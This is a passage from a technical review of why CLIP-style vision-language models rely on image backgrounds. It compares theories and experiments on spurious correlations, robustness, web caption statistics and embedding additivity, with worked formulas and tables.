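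ObjectNet is the most relevant of these datasets because it was designed to vary backgrounds. CLIP scores 3.8 points higher than EfficientNet-L2 on it, but 2.3 of those points come from using ObjectNet's own class names. Object angles and camera viewpoints also vary, so the result does not isolate the effect of the background.

The linear probe loses much of the benefit. It raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points but lowered accuracy on four of the other sets in the table. The encoder was the same, so the features that helped with sketches and odd viewpoints were still available, but the new classifier used them differently. CLIP kept part of its effective robustness with only a few training images per class, and lost more as the number of images grew. Zhang and Ré's linear probe, which lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, fits this pattern.

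Radford and colleagues did not claim to know the cause. They pointed out that CLIP also differs from ImageNet models in its large and varied training data and in its use of language.

### How contrasting captions could favour the object

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) give a mathematical argument for the stronger claim in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*. They compare how much contrastive and supervised training rely on the same spurious correlation in the data.

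In their model, a scene is a list of features $z$, such as how cow-like the animal is and how grassy the ground is. The image and its caption are both noisy linear transformations of that list. The encoders are linear too, and the loss is a simplified version of CLIP's. Under these assumptions, the similarity between an image with features $z$ and a text with features $z'$ is approximately

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} C_{ij}\, z_i\, z'_j$$

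where $C_{ij}$ is the average product, over the training pairs, of feature $i$ in the image and feature $j$ in the caption. Features that often appear together in images and captions get a large weight.

Suppose most photographs of cows show them on grass. The label $y$ is 1 for a cow and −1 for the other class. The core feature is normally distributed around $y$ with variance $\sigma^2$, which is large because cows differ in shape and colour. The background feature is always close to 1 or −1, because grass looks much the same everywhere. Its sign matches the label with probability $p$, which is close to 1 in training, but in the test data the background feature is independent of the label.

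Supervised training gives every cow the same label, so the cows' varied appearance is a less consistent clue than the grass. In this setting, the theorem by Sagawa and colleagues on large linear models limits accuracy on conflicting backgrounds to one third. In contrastive training, two photographs of cows have different captions, and the loss penalizes matching either photograph to the other's caption. The model can use each cow's appearance to tell the photographs apart, but not the grass. Xue and colleagues call this *intra-class contrasting*.

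At test time, the prompt for class $y'$ has the core feature $y'$ and a background feature of zero. An image's similarity to the prompt is then approximately

$$(1+\sigma^2)\,y' z_{\text{core}} + (2p-1)\,y' z_{\text{background}}$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and $p$ near 1, the core feature has a weight of 2 and the background a weight of 1. For a cow on a conflicting background, the similarity to the correct prompt averages 2 − 1 = 1, with a standard deviation of 2. The model is right when the similarity is positive, which happens 69% of the time. On a matching background, the average similarity is 3, and the model is right 93% of the time. The mean of the two accuracies is 81%, close to the 84% that a classifier using only the core feature would reach.

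So even in an example built to show robustness, a conflicting background lowers accuracy by 24 points. The effects of object and background are 1.00 and 0.50 standard deviations, a ratio of two to one. The estimates for Yang and colleagues' ViT had almost the same ratio (0.87 to 0.43), but this may be a coincidence, since $\sigma = 1$ was chosen for convenience. Their ResNet-50 is harder to reconcile with the theory because its ratio was close to one to one, although OpenAI trained it on the same image-caption pairs as the ViT. In the theory, the weights depend only on those pairs, so it cannot explain why the two encoders differ.

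Accuracy also depends on whether the prompt names a background, as "waterbird" does. Xue and colleagues do not consider such prompts, but their formula applies to them. If the prompt's background feature is as strong as its core feature, the weights become 3 and 2, and accuracy on conflicting backgrounds falls from 69% to 63%.

### What other classes and fuller captions add

Their other mechanism, *inter-class feature sharing*, lets a model learn about one class from captions of photographs of another. Most pictures labelled "tree" might show green leaves, so a model could learn to treat green as part of what makes something a tree. If the caption of a photograph of a wolf in winter mentions the bare trees behind it, the model can learn that trees need not be green. A supervised model gets only the label "wolf", so its training doesn't push it to learn anything about the trees. For birds,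 the equivalent would be a picture of a parked car whose caption mentions the gull on its roof.

In the mathematical version, classes come in pairs that differ in the sign of one core feature. In the training data, a stronger spurious feature always has the same sign as the core feature, but in the test data its sign is random. Weaker versions of both features appear independently of each other in the other classes. When the spurious feature is ten times as strong as the core one, and both have a third of their usual strength in the other classes, supervised accuracy is at most 60%. Contrastive training reaches 100%, but only if there are enough other classes, so the protection depends on varied data as well as on the loss. Putting these values into the paper's condition gives a minimum of about 3,600 classes.

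The protection also depends on the captions, and captions that only repeat the label give none. In the cow example, if the captions say only "cow" or "grass" without describing the particular cow, the weights become equal and accuracy on conflicting backgrounds drops to 50%. In the example with many classes, with 10,000 classes and the same strengths as before, the captions must mention about 36% of the incidental features. Below that threshold, accuracy is at most 50%.

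The type of contrast also matters. Xue and colleagues analysed a supervised contrastive loss, which pushes apart only images of different classes. In the cow example, a model trained with this loss has accuracy approaching zero on conflicting backgrounds, because it maps the cow and the grass onto the same direction in the embedding space. Wang and colleagues later proved a theorem that supports the opposite conclusion for CLIP's own loss.

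### Experiments on digits and photographs

Xue and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST handwritten digits, where the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. In training, 99.5% of the low digits had a blue background and 99.5% of the high digits had a red one, with three shades of each colour. The test images had random background colours. The captions were vectors of 200 numbers, in which one number carried information about the digit and another about the colour.

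When the captions identified the exact digit, the contrastive model was more accurate on the test images than a supervised network. Its accuracy fell substantially as more captions gave only the average value for the digit's class. Having the captions identify the exact background shade made little difference, as the theory predicts. The supervised network was more accurate on new images with the training colours, so the contrastive model's advantage did not come from being a better classifier overall.

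The experiments on photographs used MSCOCO, which contains captioned everyday scenes with 80 object classes, and 296,801 web images in 316 classes from Conceptual Captions. The shifted test data came from six ImageNet datasets. For the main comparison, the researchers froze OpenAI's pretrained CLIP encoders and trained only small three-layer networks on top, with layers 16 to 8,192 units wide.

On both datasets, the networks trained with CLIP's loss had higher effective robustness than those trained on labels, but they were less accurate on the original data. The two kinds of network had similar accuracy on the shifted data. Xue and colleagues expect a clearer advantage with more data. The frozen encoders had already learned from 400 million image-caption pairs, so this comparison tests only how the choice of loss affects the last few layers, not a whole model. Replacing the captions with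 class labels made the networks less robust, which supports the claim about captions.

To test intra-class contrasting, they trained full CLIP models from scratch on between 25% and 100% of each dataset. Leaving pairs from the same class out of the contrast reduced robustness. The same change had no evident effect on the small networks, which the researchers attribute to those networks' limited capacity. The result from the full models is probably their best evidence for the mechanism on real photographs, although the test sets vary style and viewpoint as well as background.

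### Captions or images?

Fang and colleagues had concluded a year earlier that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the images it trains on. They considered five possible causes: the size of the training set, its distribution, language during training, prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss. There was already evidence against size, since earlier work had found that training on a random subset of the same data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

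To test language, they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from the website Flickr. They then trained a CLIP model on the photographs with this text, and an ordinary classifier with the same image encoder on the photographs with their labels. The CLIP models learned more slowly, so a fair comparison needs models with similar ImageNet accuracy. The table gives two such pairs, in per cent:

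| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr text, 60% of images | 23.0 | 17.6 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| Classifier, labels, 20% of images | 22.8 | 18.4 | 8.3 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| CLIP, labels in a template, all images | 50.5 | 39.6 | 17.4 | 7.5 | 13.9 |
| Classifier, labels, all images | 48.7 | 40.2 | 21.5 | 10.8 | 15.7 |

In the first pair, the Flickr text gave no advantage on three of the four shifted sets. The exception, which Fang and colleagues do not dwell on, is ObjectNet, where the CLIP model is 2.2 points ahead. Interpolating between their other results gives a lead of roughly one to two points at most accuracy levels. The lead disappears when the captions contain only the label in a template such as "A photo of a {label}". Both the lead and its disappearance fit Xue and colleagues' account of rich captions, and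 ObjectNet is the dataset where backgrounds vary most deliberately. However, the accuracies are very low, and a two-point lead is far smaller than the advantage of OpenAI's CLIP.

In a separate experiment, Fang and colleagues trained a model with almost no language. They started with a model trained by SimCLR on only the images from YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images. They then trained it further on the 1.7 million images whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using that name as the label. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets. CLIP, trained on all the images and captions, reached 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, and both were more robust than models trained on ImageNet.

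The remaining candidates did no better. In over a hundred experiments with prompts, any apparent gain in effective robustness was no larger than mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses could produce. Models trained contrastively on ImageNet images without text also had little or no effective robustness.

Xue and colleagues replied that varied images are not the only cause of the robustness. The YFCC experiment does not rule out their mechanism, because SimCLR also contrasts individual images, including images of the same class. But they argue that training a supervised classifier on top of such a model should bring the spurious correlations back, and in that experiment most of the robustness remained. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still treats whether the loss, the data or the captions are responsible as an open question.

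If Fang and colleagues are right, Radford and colleagues' argument holds only in a weaker form. Zero-shot use avoids retraining CLIP on a narrow dataset, and captions make it practical to train on varied images without labelling them by hand, but the contrastive objective itself would add little protection.

### Does CLIP only recognize near-copies?

CLIP's varied training data might help simply because it includes web images almost identical to the test images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) found near-duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch in LAION-400M, a public web dataset, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy was 35% on sketches with no close match in the training data and up to 69% on sketches with a duplicate.

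They tested this explanation by removing the closest matches to the test images and retraining CLIP. They started with a deduplicated collection of about 201 million images, including ImageNet. For each test image, they used an existing CLIP model to find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one was. The remaining data were therefore no closer to the test set than ImageNet was.

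For ImageNet-Sketch, this meant deleting 8.3 million images, and accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14%, so roughly 31 points of effective robustness remained. For ObjectNet, it meant deleting only 266,025 images, and accuracy fell from 44.0% to 43.7%. Near-copies therefore contribute little to CLIP's accuracy on objects against random backgrounds.

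Mayilvahanan and colleagues attribute the rest to the scale and diversity of the data, but did not test the two separately. Their pruning also left sketches of other objects in the training set, so a CLIP model that had seen no sketch of a particular dog could still have learned from sketches of cats. Similarly, deleting every picture of a gull in a bamboo forest would leave pictures of other birds there. Their result is compatible with inter-class feature sharing but does not show that it is the cause.

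### Blond men in CelebA

Supervised models commonly fail on blond men in CelebA, but zero-shot CLIP does not, which also seems to support the view. Yang and colleagues concluded from this that CLIP had not learned the correlation between gender and hair colour. They used only two CLIP image encoders, whereas *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) covers 194 models.

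Radford and colleagues' argument easily accounts for this result if the shortage of blond men is mainly a feature of CelebA. The prompts would also help, because a prompt about blond hair names the core feature directly, while "waterbird" names a background. CelebA is weaker evidence that the contrastive loss itself offers protection, because nobody knows how strongly OpenAI's web data link blond hair to women. If the link is weak, there was little correlation for CLIP to learn in the first place.

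### Predictions for conflicting backgrounds

The view allows that CLIP may use backgrounds, but predicts that it will lose less accuracy on conflicting backgrounds than an ImageNet classifier that is equally accurate on matching ones. This is effective robustness measured across two kinds of background instead of two datasets. To test the prediction, one would plot ordinary ImageNet models' accuracy on conflicting backgrounds against their accuracy on matching backgrounds, fit a line, and check whether CLIP lies above it.

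Xue and colleagues' theory makes a stronger prediction, at least for prompts that do not name a background. If the captions describe the object in detail, the object should outweigh the background even when the two usually appear together in the pretraining data. Apart from any class offset, CLIP should then classify most objects on conflicting backgrounds correctly. Radford and colleagues' argument implies this only for correlations specific to the test dataset, so natural photographs of animals in places where people seldom photograph them would distinguish the two claims.

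If Fang and colleagues are right about the cause, two models trained on the same varied images, one with captions and one without, should lose about the same amount of accuracy when the background conflicts. More images from the same sources should raise accuracy on both kinds of background but should not move CLIP further above the line.

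## The view that CLIP learns backgrounds from web captions

The same contrastive loss can teach CLIP to rely on backgrounds. Suppose the training data include a photograph of a duck on a pond with the caption "a duck". Whoever wrote the caption had no reason to mention the pond, since anyone can see it. CLIP has to pick this caption out of the 32,768 in the batch, most of which are about other things, such as shoes or football matches. Both the duck and the pond help to rule those out, and nothing in the training data indicates which part of the picture the word "duck" refers to.

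Suppose 60% of the photographs captioned "a duck" show a pond, compared with 2% of all photographs. That caption is then 30 times as likely for a photograph with a pond as for one chosen at random. CLIP's loss is lowest when the similarity between an image and a caption, divided by the temperature, tracks the logarithm of how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. If CLIP could make out only the pond, the pond should therefore add log 30, or 3.4, to the scaled similarity. At a temperature of 0.01, the lowest OpenAI allowed, that is a difference of 0.034 in cosine similarity.

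The text encoder gives the caption "a duck" the same embedding for all of these photographs. Training moves that embedding towards the photographs with this caption and away from the others in the batch. In the example, 60% of the photographs with the caption contain a pond, but only about 2% of the others do, so the embedding moves towards ponds as well as ducks. As a result, a hen beside a pond matches "a duck" better than it should, and a duck in a car park matches it less well than it should.

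The pond matters less once the encoder has recognized the duck, because "a duck" is then a likely caption with or without a pond, and an ideal model would give the pond no further weight. The background helps most when the duck is small, badly lit or hard for the encoder to tell from other birds. Two encoders trained on the same captions could therefore use backgrounds to different degrees, as Yang and colleagues' ResNet-50 and ViT seem to.

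Something similar happens with objects that often appear together. Kim, Koepke and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, removed a frisbee from a photograph of dogs and had another model fill in the gap. CLIP still matched the picture to the caption "Two dogs sharing a frisbee in their mouth in the snow". The rest of the scene was apparently enough for CLIP to accept the word "frisbee". This is one example, and the dogs' poses may have suggested a frisbee.

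### The background as an unstated part of the caption

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, state the idea formally. (SAGE itself is a method for choosing prompts that reduce the problem.) They treat the background as a part of the caption that the writer left out. The caption "a photo of a landbird" might have gone on to mention the forest, and the model has to average over everything it might have mentioned. With $u$ for the image embedding, $v$ for the caption embedding and $b$ for the embedding of the missing description, the average is

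$$p(v \mid u) = \int p(v \mid u, b)\, p(b \mid u)\, db$$

There is a matching formula for the probability of the image given the caption. If nearly all the landbird photographs in the pretraining data show land, one value of $b$ dominates both averages. Ye and colleagues define a *multimodal spurious bias* as the case where adding that value changes almost nothing:

$$p(v \mid u) \approx p(v \mid u, b) \quad\text{and}\quad p(u \mid v) \approx p(u \mid v, b)$$

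On this view, the model treats "a photo of a landbird" like "a photo of a landbird on land". A gull in a forest matches the "on land" part, so the model may choose the landbird caption over "a photo of a waterbird".

The two conditions alone do not identify a bias, because they also hold if the background makes no difference to the model. Ye and colleagues rule out that case by also requiring the background to be almost certain given either the image or the caption.

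The proof that a model with this bias leans towards the wrong class assumes much of its conclusion. For the gull in the forest, it assumes that the correct caption has a probability close to zero because the background is land. A model that gave the correct caption so little probability would already be making the mistake. The definition usefully describes the error, but explaining why training produces it requires a model of the training.

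### A theorem about strong backgrounds

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) use almost the same mathematical setup as Xue and colleagues but reach a much more pessimistic result.

As in the cow example, $y$ is the label, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the core feature and $p$ is the probability that the background matches the label in training. The background feature is now centred on $\mu$ or $-\mu$ instead of 1 or −1, with variance $\sigma_b^2$. The number $\mu$ is the strength of the background, on a scale where the core feature has strength 1. The theorem makes these assumptions:

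- The core feature varies more than the background feature, and its variance does not shrink as the dataset grows.
- The background matches the class in nearly all the training data, so $p$ is close to 1.
- The background is strong, with $\mu$ at least $1 + \sigma^2/2$.
- Both encoders are linear, and images and captions have at least as many dimensions, up to a constant factor, as there are training pairs.
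- The loss is a linearized version of CLIP's, which subtracts the average similarity of matched pairs from that of mismatched pairs and adds a penalty on large weights.

In CLIP's real loss, a pair that the model already matches confidently contributes little, so the model gains less from learning the pond once it recognizes the duck. The linearized loss omits this effect, so the pond counts in full however obvious the duck is.

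With enough training data, the error rate on conflicting backgrounds is then at least

$$\Phi\left(\frac{2\mu p - 2 - \sigma^2}{D}\right), \qquad D = \sqrt{(1+\sigma^2)^2\sigma^2 + (2\mu p - 1)^2\sigma_b^2}$$

and the accuracy on matching backgrounds is at least $\Phi\big((2\mu p + \sigma^2)/D\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

With a core variance of 1, a background strength of 2, a background standard deviation of 0.5 and $p$ close to 1, $D = \sqrt{4 + 2.25} = 2.5$. The error on conflicting backgrounds is then at least $\Phi(0.4)$, or about 65%, and the accuracy on matching backgrounds is at least $\Phi(2)$, or about 98%. A classifier that ignored the background would get 84% right in both cases.

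The derivation appears to contain a slip. In the setup as defined, the average product of the core and background features is $\mu(2p-1)$, but the proof uses $2\mu p - 1$. For test images with a conflicting background, the proof also centres the background feature on $-1$ instead of $-\mu$. The expressions agree only when $\mu = 1$, the case Xue and colleagues studied.

With the corrected terms, the core feature and the background in the example each have a weight of 2. A conflicting image then has an average score of $2 \times 1 - 2 \times 2 = -2$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5}$, and the error is about 81%. On matching backgrounds, the average score is 6 and the accuracy is about 99.6%. The printed bounds are still true when $p$ is close to 1, because the corrected error and accuracy are both above their printed minimums.

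Wang and colleagues also conclude that CLIP's objective offers no more robustness than ordinary supervised training. The theorem can't show this, because it gives no bound for a supervised model. In the example, a classifier that used only the background would get almost every conflicting image wrong, whereas CLIP would get 19% right. CLIP could therefore fail badly and still be more robust than a supervised model.

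### Where the two theories part

Xue and colleagues give the object and the background the same average strength. They also require the object's variance to be at least 1 and the background's to shrink towards zero as the dataset grows. Wang and colleagues let the background be stronger than the object, and require this to be so by a margin that increases with the object's variance. The formula for similarity is the same in both papers once the slip is corrected, so a single condition separates their conclusions. With $p$ close to 1, CLIP gets more than half of the conflicting images right when

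$$1 + \sigma^2 > \mu^2$$

The left side grows as the objects vary more in appearance, and the right side grows with the strength of the background. Variation in appearance matters because each caption in this setup describes its own object in detail. The next table shows accuracy on conflicting backgrounds, calculated from the corrected formula with a background standard deviation of 0.5.

| Background strength | Core variance 1 | Core variance 4 |
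|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 66% |
| 1.41 | 50% | 62% |
| 2 | 19% | 54% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 35% |
| Background ignored | 84% | 69% |

The first row is Xue and colleagues' case, and the third is the example from the previous section. In the third row, a core variance of 4 is enough to raise accuracy from 19% to just above chance. Greater variance also makes the object harder to classify on its own, so the last figure in that column is only 69%.

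Web photographs probably include both cases. A duck far out on a lake takes up little of the picture, while a close-up of its head leaves little room for any background. Wang and colleagues call a background strong when it takes up a relatively large part of the image, as it does in many wildlife photographs. But area is a poor measure of strength, because a few hundred pixels showing the bill can be enough to identify a duck. Real backgrounds also vary more than either theory suggests. Grass may look much the same everywhere, but "land" includes forests, deserts and car parks.

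A limited search found no measurement of either quantity in web photographs. There is no obvious way to measure them, because the features in the theory are abstractions and their strength in a real model depends partly on the encoder.

The Waterbirds results give an indirect estimate. In the theory, the ratio of the object's effect to the background's is $(1+\sigma^2)/\big(\mu^2(2p-1)\big)$. A ratio above 1 means the object usually determines the prediction when the two conflict, apart from any class offset. The effects calculated earlier give ratios of 1.1 for Yang and colleagues' ResNet-50 and 2.0 for their ViT. The ratio is 3.1 for the OpenAI model that Ranasinghe and colleagues tested with species names, and 0.6 for the model they trained on 12 million pairs.

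Only the last of these models is on Wang and colleagues' side of the line, and the ResNet-50 is close to that line. This suggests that the background causes many errors in OpenAI's models but usually does not outweigh the bird by itself. The estimate is rough, because Waterbirds has only a few kinds of scene and its class names mention backgrounds. It also does not explain the difference between the ResNet-50 and the ViT.

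An earlier test compared captions instead of image features. *What Vision-Language Models 'See' when they See Scenes* (2021) reports that CLIP gives captions about the objects in a picture a higher probability than captions about the type of scene. This fits the idea that CLIP relies more on objects than on scenes, although captions that mention specific objects may simply contain more detail for CLIP to match.

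### Fine-tuning CLIP on coloured backgrounds

To test their theory, Wang and colleagues built ColoredCOCO, a dataset that places objects from nine classes of COCO photographs on coloured backgrounds. In the training data, 80% of the images in each class have a background colour assigned to that class, and the other 20% are spread over ten other colours. In the conflicting test data, the objects in each class appear on the eight colours assigned to the other classes.

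They fine-tuned two of OpenAI's models with CLIP's own loss, using one of two caption templates. One template names only the object ("a photo of" followed by the label), and the other adds the colour of the background. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same image encoders with ordinary supervised training and a new classifier on top. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Training | ResNet-50, usual colours | ResNet-50, conflicting | ViT-B/16, usual colours | ViT-B/16, conflicting |
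|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 69.7 | 68.3 | 73.1 | 71.2 |
| CLIP loss, object named | 95.7 | 0.8 | 97.9 | 21.0 |
| CLIP loss, object and colour named | 94.1 | 0.2 | 97.1 | 1.7 |
| Supervised | 94.4 | 5.3 | 94.8 | 1.3 |

Random guessing among nine classes would get 11% right, so most of the fine-tuned models did far worse than chance on conflicting colours. They had evidently learned to identify the class by its colour. With the ResNet-50, training with CLIP's loss gave slightly lower accuracy than supervised training. With the ViT, it reached 21% when the captions named only the object, 20 points above supervised training. Wang and colleagues do not treat this as meaningful robustness, which is reasonable because accuracy still fell by 77 points, but the experiment is worth repeating with several training runs to check the 20-point gap.

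Naming the background in the captions did not help either model, although it might have led them to associate a red background with the word "red" rather than with "dog". The linearized theory predicts no benefit, because the weight that an object prompt gives to a background depends only on how often that background appears in images whose captions name the object. Changing "a dog" to "a dog on a red background" does not change that frequency. The prediction fits the ResNet-50 result, but the theory does not explain why the ViT lost 19 points when the captions named the colour.

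The experiment tests fine-tuning, not pretraining. The zero-shot models lost less than 2 points on conflicting colours, presumably because web captions do not link these objects to these colours. The experiment shows that CLIP's loss can create a strong dependence on backgrounds when the data contain a strong correlation, but not that pretraining on 400 million varied pairs made CLIP depend strongly on backgrounds such as ponds and forests.

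It is also weak evidence against Xue and colleagues' theory. Under that theory, CLIP has no advantage when captions only repeat the label, as the template "a photo of a dog" does. A test could distinguish between the two theories by using captions that describe each dog's colour, breed and posture while keeping the 80% correlation between dogs and a background.

Wang and colleagues addressed another objection, that CLIP's text encoder might not understand the captions well enough. They repeated the comparison on coloured digits, replacing the text with a code that perfectly represented the digit and its colour. Contrastive and supervised training again gave similar results, within about 4 points of each other in every setting. In one two-class version, the digit agreed with the label 75% of the time and the colour 90%. When the researchers reversed the colours at test time, the contrastive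 model classified 16.4% of the images correctly and the supervised model 17.1%.

This similarity comes partly from the experiment's design. Because each digit and colour had a perfect code, the researchers could replace the contrastive loss with two classification tasks, one for the digit and one for the colour. The "contrastive" model was therefore a supervised classifier with an extra output. The codes also did not distinguish one handwritten 3 from another, so this version left out the variation within a class that Xue and colleagues' argument depends on.

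### Counting backgrounds in web data

If CLIP learns its backgrounds from web captions, it should do worst on the backgrounds that seldom accompany an animal on the web. Wang and colleagues checked this for CounterAnimal, their collection of animal photographs, which pairs an "easy" background with a "hard" one for each species according to how accurate one CLIP model was. They searched LAION-5B, a public collection of web images and captions, for each animal's name and counted the backgrounds in the 100 most relevant results. They left out cartoons, irrelevant pictures and unclear backgrounds. Some of the counts were:

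| Animal | Easy background | Images | Hard background | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | 17 | Grass | 1 |
| Black swan | Water | 13 | Ground | 0 |
| Pelican | Water | 19 | Sky | 4 |
| Arctic fox | Snow | 23 | Grass | 26 |
| Beaver | Water | 6 | Grass | 7 |

The paper's text mentions ten animals, but its table lists 44. The easy background is the more common one for 36 of them and the less common one for seven, with one tie. This is the most direct evidence for the caption view, because CLIP's accuracy determined which background was easy, while the background counts came from a separate search.

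However, the search may not have been entirely independent of CLIP. If the tool ranked images by their CLIP similarity to the animal's name, as search tools for LAION often do, pictures with typical backgrounds would have ranked higher, and the counts would partly reflect the bias they were meant to explain. Some counts are also very small, such as those for flamingos, which had one picture on water and none against the sky. A random sample of captions that mention each animal would avoid the first problem, and a larger sample would help with the second.

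These are counts of what the images show. A limited search found no direct count of how often web captions name the background. The closest is in *SuperCLIP* (2025), which gives keyword counts for 10 million captions from DataComp-1B, another public web dataset. The pairs it lists, such as an animal with a tree, each appear in at most 1,300 captions, or 0.013%. Calculating the share of animal captions that name the surroundings would also require the total number of captions that mention an animal. A search for the word "animal" would miss a caption that mentions only a deer.

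Research on MSCOCO, where paid annotators wrote the captions, supports the assumption that people leave things out of captions. *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023) reports that in a significant portion of MSCOCO's image-caption pairs, the caption omits at least one object in the picture. *Understanding Cross-modal Interactions in V&L Models that Generate Scene Descriptions* (2022) describes the captions as highly object-centric. To get scene descriptions, the researchers had to ask people where each of about 15,000 pictures was taken. But as *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) points out, annotators wrote MSCOCO's captions under controlled conditions, which is very different from collecting whatever text accompanies an image online.

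Web captions can repeat text that appears in the image rather than describe the object or scene. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) found that 54.6% of the images in LAION-2B contain written text, and that about 15% of the words in the captions also appear in the image. The paper suggests that training on these pairs biases CLIP towards spotting text, because a model can match many of them by reading. Lettering on a mug works the same way as the pond, since it helps CLIP find the mug's caption without recognizing the mug.

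The LAION-5B counts can also be used to check the theorem's assumption that the background nearly always matches the class. Across all 44 animals, the search found 1,067 images with the easy background and 346 with the hard one, so 76% had the easy background. Putting $p = 0.76$ into the corrected formula, with the other values from the worked example, raises the predicted accuracy on conflicting backgrounds from 19% to about 50%. For polar bears, 17 of the 18 images have snow, and the same calculation gives about 24%.

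## The view that CLIP encodes the object but lets the background outweigh it

When CLIP labels a gull in a forest "landbird", its embedding may contain both the gull and the forest, with the forest counting for more when CLIP compares the embedding with the class prompts. Zaazou and Thomas favour this explanation over the possibility that the image encoder missed the gull. Kirichenko and colleagues found much the same in supervised networks, which recognized birds well on grey backgrounds but misclassified them on mismatched ones.

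This explanation describes the trained model, so it can be true whatever CLIP learned from web captions. It matters most when choosing a fix. If the embedding encodes the gull, a better way of comparing image and text embeddings could detect it without any change to the encoder, but no choice of prompts will help if the encoder didn't capture it.

### How the forest can reverse the answer

Suppose an image embedding $u$ is roughly a sum of three vectors:

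$$u \approx \bar{u} + o + b$$

Here $\bar{u}$ is the average embedding of all images, $o$ is what the object adds to it, and $b$ is what the background adds. Write $d = v_{\text{water}} - v_{\text{land}}$ for the difference between the two prompt embeddings, so that CLIP answers "waterbird" when $u \cdot d$ is positive. Then

$$u \cdot d \approx \bar{u} \cdot d + o \cdot d + b \cdot d$$

The first term is the same for every image and acts as a class offset. The second depends only on the bird and the third only on the scene. CLIP also scales each embedding to length 1, which multiplies all three terms by the same positive number and so cannot change the answer.

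In an invented example, a gull adds 0.015 to the score, a sparrow subtracts 0.015, the sea adds 0.020, and a forest subtracts 0.020. The constant is −0.002.

| Picture | Bird term | Background term | Constant | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull at sea | +0.015 | +0.020 | −0.002 | +0.033 | Waterbird |
| Gull in a forest | +0.015 | −0.020 | −0.002 | −0.007 | Landbird |
| Sparrow in a forest | −0.015 | −0.020 | −0.002 | −0.037 | Landbird |
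| Sparrow at sea | −0.015 | +0.020 | −0.002 | +0.003 | Waterbird |

The gull contributes as much to the score in the forest as it does at sea, but the forest changes the answer from "waterbird" to "landbird". If CLIP multiplies similarities by 100, the maximum OpenAI allowed, a score of −0.007 makes "landbird" about twice as likely as "waterbird". Without the forest term, the score would be +0.013 and the answer would be correct.

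The background term depends on the prompts as well as the image. It can be large because the forest shifts the image embedding a long way, or because the two prompts differ mainly in how well they match forests, as "waterbird" and "landbird" may. With the prompts "a photo of a gull" and "a photo of a pelican", the same forest might add almost nothing to the score, since neither bird is associated with forests. If training moves the text embedding of "a duck" towards ponds, as in the caption account, $d$ gains a background component even if the image encoder represents ducks perfectly.

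Adding a bird term and a forest term assumes that the forest does not change how the encoder represents the gull. If leaves hide the bill, or the encoder picks up less of the bird in a cluttered scene, the bird term shrinks, and subtracting the forest term would not restore it. Yang and colleagues' group accuracies fit such a sum fairly well, but they are only four averages, so they cannot show whether it holds for a single image.

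### The additivity test

Zaazou and Thomas tested whether embeddings add up in this way. They pasted random objects from MS-COCO onto random scenes from Places365, a version of the Places collection, to make 300,000 composite images. An encoder then embedded the object alone, the background alone and the composite, giving three vectors of length 1, $v_a$, $v_b$ and $v_{a,b}$. The linear additivity score is the cosine similarity between the composite's embedding and the sum of the other two:

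$$S = \frac{v_{a,b} \cdot (v_a + v_b)}{\lVert v_{a,b} \rVert\,\lVert v_a + v_b \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means that the composite points in exactly the same direction as the sum. These are the averages for encoders of two sizes:

| Encoder | Training | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | Images and text | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet-21K | Class labels | 0.75 | 0.74 |
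| MAE | Images only | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet-1K | Class labels | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 0.66 | 0.64 |

ImageNet-1K is the usual 1,000-class version of ImageNet, and ImageNet-21K is a larger one. The scores varied little between composites, with standard deviations between 0.02 and 0.07. CLIP also scored highest among the ConvNeXt encoders, at 0.79.

The paper concludes that models trained on images and text keep the background as a strong, separate part of the embedding, and that this may explain their background errors.

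### The missing baseline

A score of 0.82 is less impressive than it sounds because the embeddings of unrelated images already point in similar directions. The paper itself notes that natural images occupy only a narrow cone of the embedding space. It compares the encoders with one another but does not report how similar the object and background embeddings were to begin with.

The score depends heavily on that similarity, $c$. By the same calculation as for the text encoders, an encoder that ignored the background completely would score $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$. If the composite were replaced by an unrelated image that also had similarity $c$ to each of the other two, the score would be $2c/\sqrt{2+2c}$.

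| Similarity $c$ of object and background | Score if the encoder ignores the background | Score for an unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

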